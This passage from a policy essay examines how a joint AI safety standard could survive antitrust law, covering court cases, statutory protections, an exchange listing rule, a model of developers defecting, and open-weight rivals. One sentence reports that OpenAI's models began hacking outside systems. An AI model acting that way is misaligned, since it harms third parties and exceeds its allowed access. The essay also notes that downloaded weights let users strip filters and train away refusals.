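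The Supreme Court held ASME liable for the scheme, even though ASME hadn't approved it or gained from it, because the people involved had acted with ASME's apparent authority. A consortium for AI would run the same risk if it let a rival's engineer say whether a new kind of filter met its criterion, since an informal reply could do as much damage as a formal vote.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a building. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association, paid their expenses and told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The manufacturers had followed the association's rules, and many governments routinely adopted the code, but the Supreme Court refused them the antitrust immunity that companies have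 when they lobby the government. The Court observed that standards can benefit competition when they rest on expert judgement and the procedures keep members with a stake in the outcome from biasing it.

Six developers wouldn't need to recruit anyone, since they could outvote a newcomer from the start. Like the evidence on gaming, the two cases support a division of labour in which developers contribute knowledge and people without a product to protect interpret the criterion. The cases also give a consortium reason to keep minutes, publish its interpretations and let a rejected company appeal.

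### Legal protections for a joint standard

Congress reduced the antitrust risk for some standard-setters with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying organisation's standards work, and an organisation that notifies the two federal antitrust agencies is liable only for actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, it needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and decisions by consensus. A body governed only by its member companies might fail the balance requirement. The act does not protect the companies that take part, so OpenAI or Google could still face triple damages for misusing the process.

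An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, similarly protects joint research ventures and their member companies. A project to build the shared pool of 3,000 secret requests might well qualify. The Act would not cover an exchange of launch dates or prices that the research didn't need.

A supervised SRO has more protection, because courts will set antitrust law aside where a regulatory scheme couldn't work otherwise, but this protection isn't automatic. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone and wire links with a Texas dealer and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court allowed the dealer's antitrust claim, largely because the exchange had given no notice or hearing. An AI body that rejected a developer's research without giving reasons would be open to a similar claim, even if it operated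 under a statute.

Encouragement from the White House offers only limited protection against antitrust claims. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved their joint buying programmes, but the Court held that this gave them no immunity. One of the task force's vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and prosecutors may be reluctant to challenge an accord that the president signed. But a rival or a customer could still sue, and a later administration might take a different view.

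The Defense Production Act, which Thomas suggests the president could use to sponsor a voluntary body, offers companies a more dependable defence against antitrust claims. Section 708 allows the president or a delegate to form voluntary agreements with companies to meet a threat to national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials must attend the meetings and keep records. Companies that act within the agreement can use the defence unless they acted in order to break the antitrust laws.

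The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up an agreement in August 2020 that let competing companies coordinate the supply of protective equipment and other medical goods. A similar agreement for AI could let developers discuss test results for unreleased models, or even coordinate a delay, with officials present. Joining would be voluntary, and each agreement lasts at most five years. Congress also has to renew the act periodically.

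### A standard through a stock exchange

An existing SRO, the Long-Term Stock Exchange, has offered another route. According to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), published on December 1, the exchange would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting on them. The exchange is a small American one, approved by the SEC in 2019, whose rules ask listed companies to plan for the long term. Like every national stock exchange, it is an SRO and must submit rule changes to the SEC.

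This plan has some features that the accord lacks. Its reports would be public, the examination would happen every year, and an exchange can delist a company that breaks its rules. Shareholders might also have grounds to sue a company that misled investors about how well it had checked its safeguards, which would give companies a financial reason to be accurate.

But a listing standard reaches only companies that choose to list on the exchange. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia list their shares on Nasdaq. OpenAI has put off going public, Basu reports, so it has no listing to lose. Developers that found the standard too strict could list elsewhere, which gives an exchange that wants their business a reason to keep the standard lenient.

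Congress solved this problem for financial audits after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the SEC had to make every national exchange require independent audit committees, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by moving its shares to another exchange. A similar law could require every listed developer to have an independent board committee, the accord's fourth layer.

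Without such a law, the rule could be vulnerable in court. In December 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's approval of Nasdaq rules on disclosing the diversity of company boards, finding that the rules weren't related to the purposes of the securities laws. The exchange would have a better argument, since an AI disaster could ruin a developer's shareholders, but opponents would cite that decision. The SEC's review could also take up to 240 days, so if it published the proposal in mid-December, it might not decide until August 2027.

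The examination would cover companies' policies and safeguards. That might include how they check AI-written research, if the exchange defined "safeguards" broadly in its final rule. An examiner could ask how many results supporting a safeguard came from agents and how many of those someone had rerun. Investors probably wouldn't know how to interpret a miss rate, but they could compare these counts across companies and from year to year.

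### When a developer breaks ranks

Each developer can gain by quietly ignoring a standard that the others follow. Suppose a release earns 10 when everyone complies. A developer that skips the standard earns 15 per release until its rivals notice. They then abandon the standard too, and everyone earns 6 from then on, because customers trust the products less. Let δ be how much the developer values each release relative to the one before it, and k the number of releases before its rivals notice. Complying pays if

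10 ≥ 15 × (1 − δᵏ) + 6 × δᵏ

which means δᵏ must be at least 5/9. If rivals notice after one release, δ has to be at least 0.56, a condition that most stable businesses would meet. If they take four releases to notice, δ has to be at least 0.86.

The numbers are invented, but in general agreements last longer when cheating is discovered quickly and when the companies care about future releases. Frontier AI meets neither condition well. Outsiders can't see whether a developer ran fresh trials before relying on its agents' filter, and a developer that expects the next model to decide which company wins has little reason to care about later releases. Publishing counts of rerun results would help by making k smaller.

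The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a short joint statement signed by Amodei and other leading figures, who disagree with each other about much else. They ask for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for coordinating don't exist yet. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* goes further, arguing that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation.

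Past promises have had a mixed record. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The pledge, as METR quotes it, also said that in the extreme, companies would "not develop or deploy a model" whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, so it could also change them.

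In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own, citing its competitors. OpenAI's framework already let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparable model without them. Critics reasonably see these as signs that companies loosen voluntary limits just when keeping them becomes a disadvantage. But a promise to stop alone is different from a promise to stop if everyone else does, and Anthropic has kept asking for rules that would bind its rivals too. Its retreat is better evidence against six separate standards than against a single standard with some means of enforcement.

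Companies sometimes hold back without an agreement. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. But on the day of the signing, according to Basu, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outsiders learned of those warnings from journalists, and press reports are a slow and unreliable way to detect defection.

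### Developers outside the agreement

An American accord can't bind developers elsewhere, and the strongest models with openly downloadable weights come from China. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's filter or train it to stop refusing, and the developer can't recall it. The best open models are some months behind the best American ones, so for now the most dangerous capabilities would appear first in models covered by a common American standard. But if a capability reached open models six months later, strict American filters would mainly provide six months to strengthen other defences.

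American companies can use these models too, so if an American developer adopted a costly standard and lost customers to them, it would have a good excuse to weaken the standard. A rule for buyers could reduce that pressure. For instance, the government could buy only from suppliers whose models met the standard, wherever the developer was based.

An agreement could include Chinese companies. Zhipu AI, one of the original sixteen companies at Seoul, is Chinese, although it wasn't among the twelve that had published a policy by March 2025. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, Rugaber and colleagues report, but Trump saw little reason to do more while the United States was ahead. The two sides could use such a channel to warn each other about a flawed safety method without revealing much about their models. A common miss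 rate would require each country to let the other, or someone both trusted, check its developers' work.
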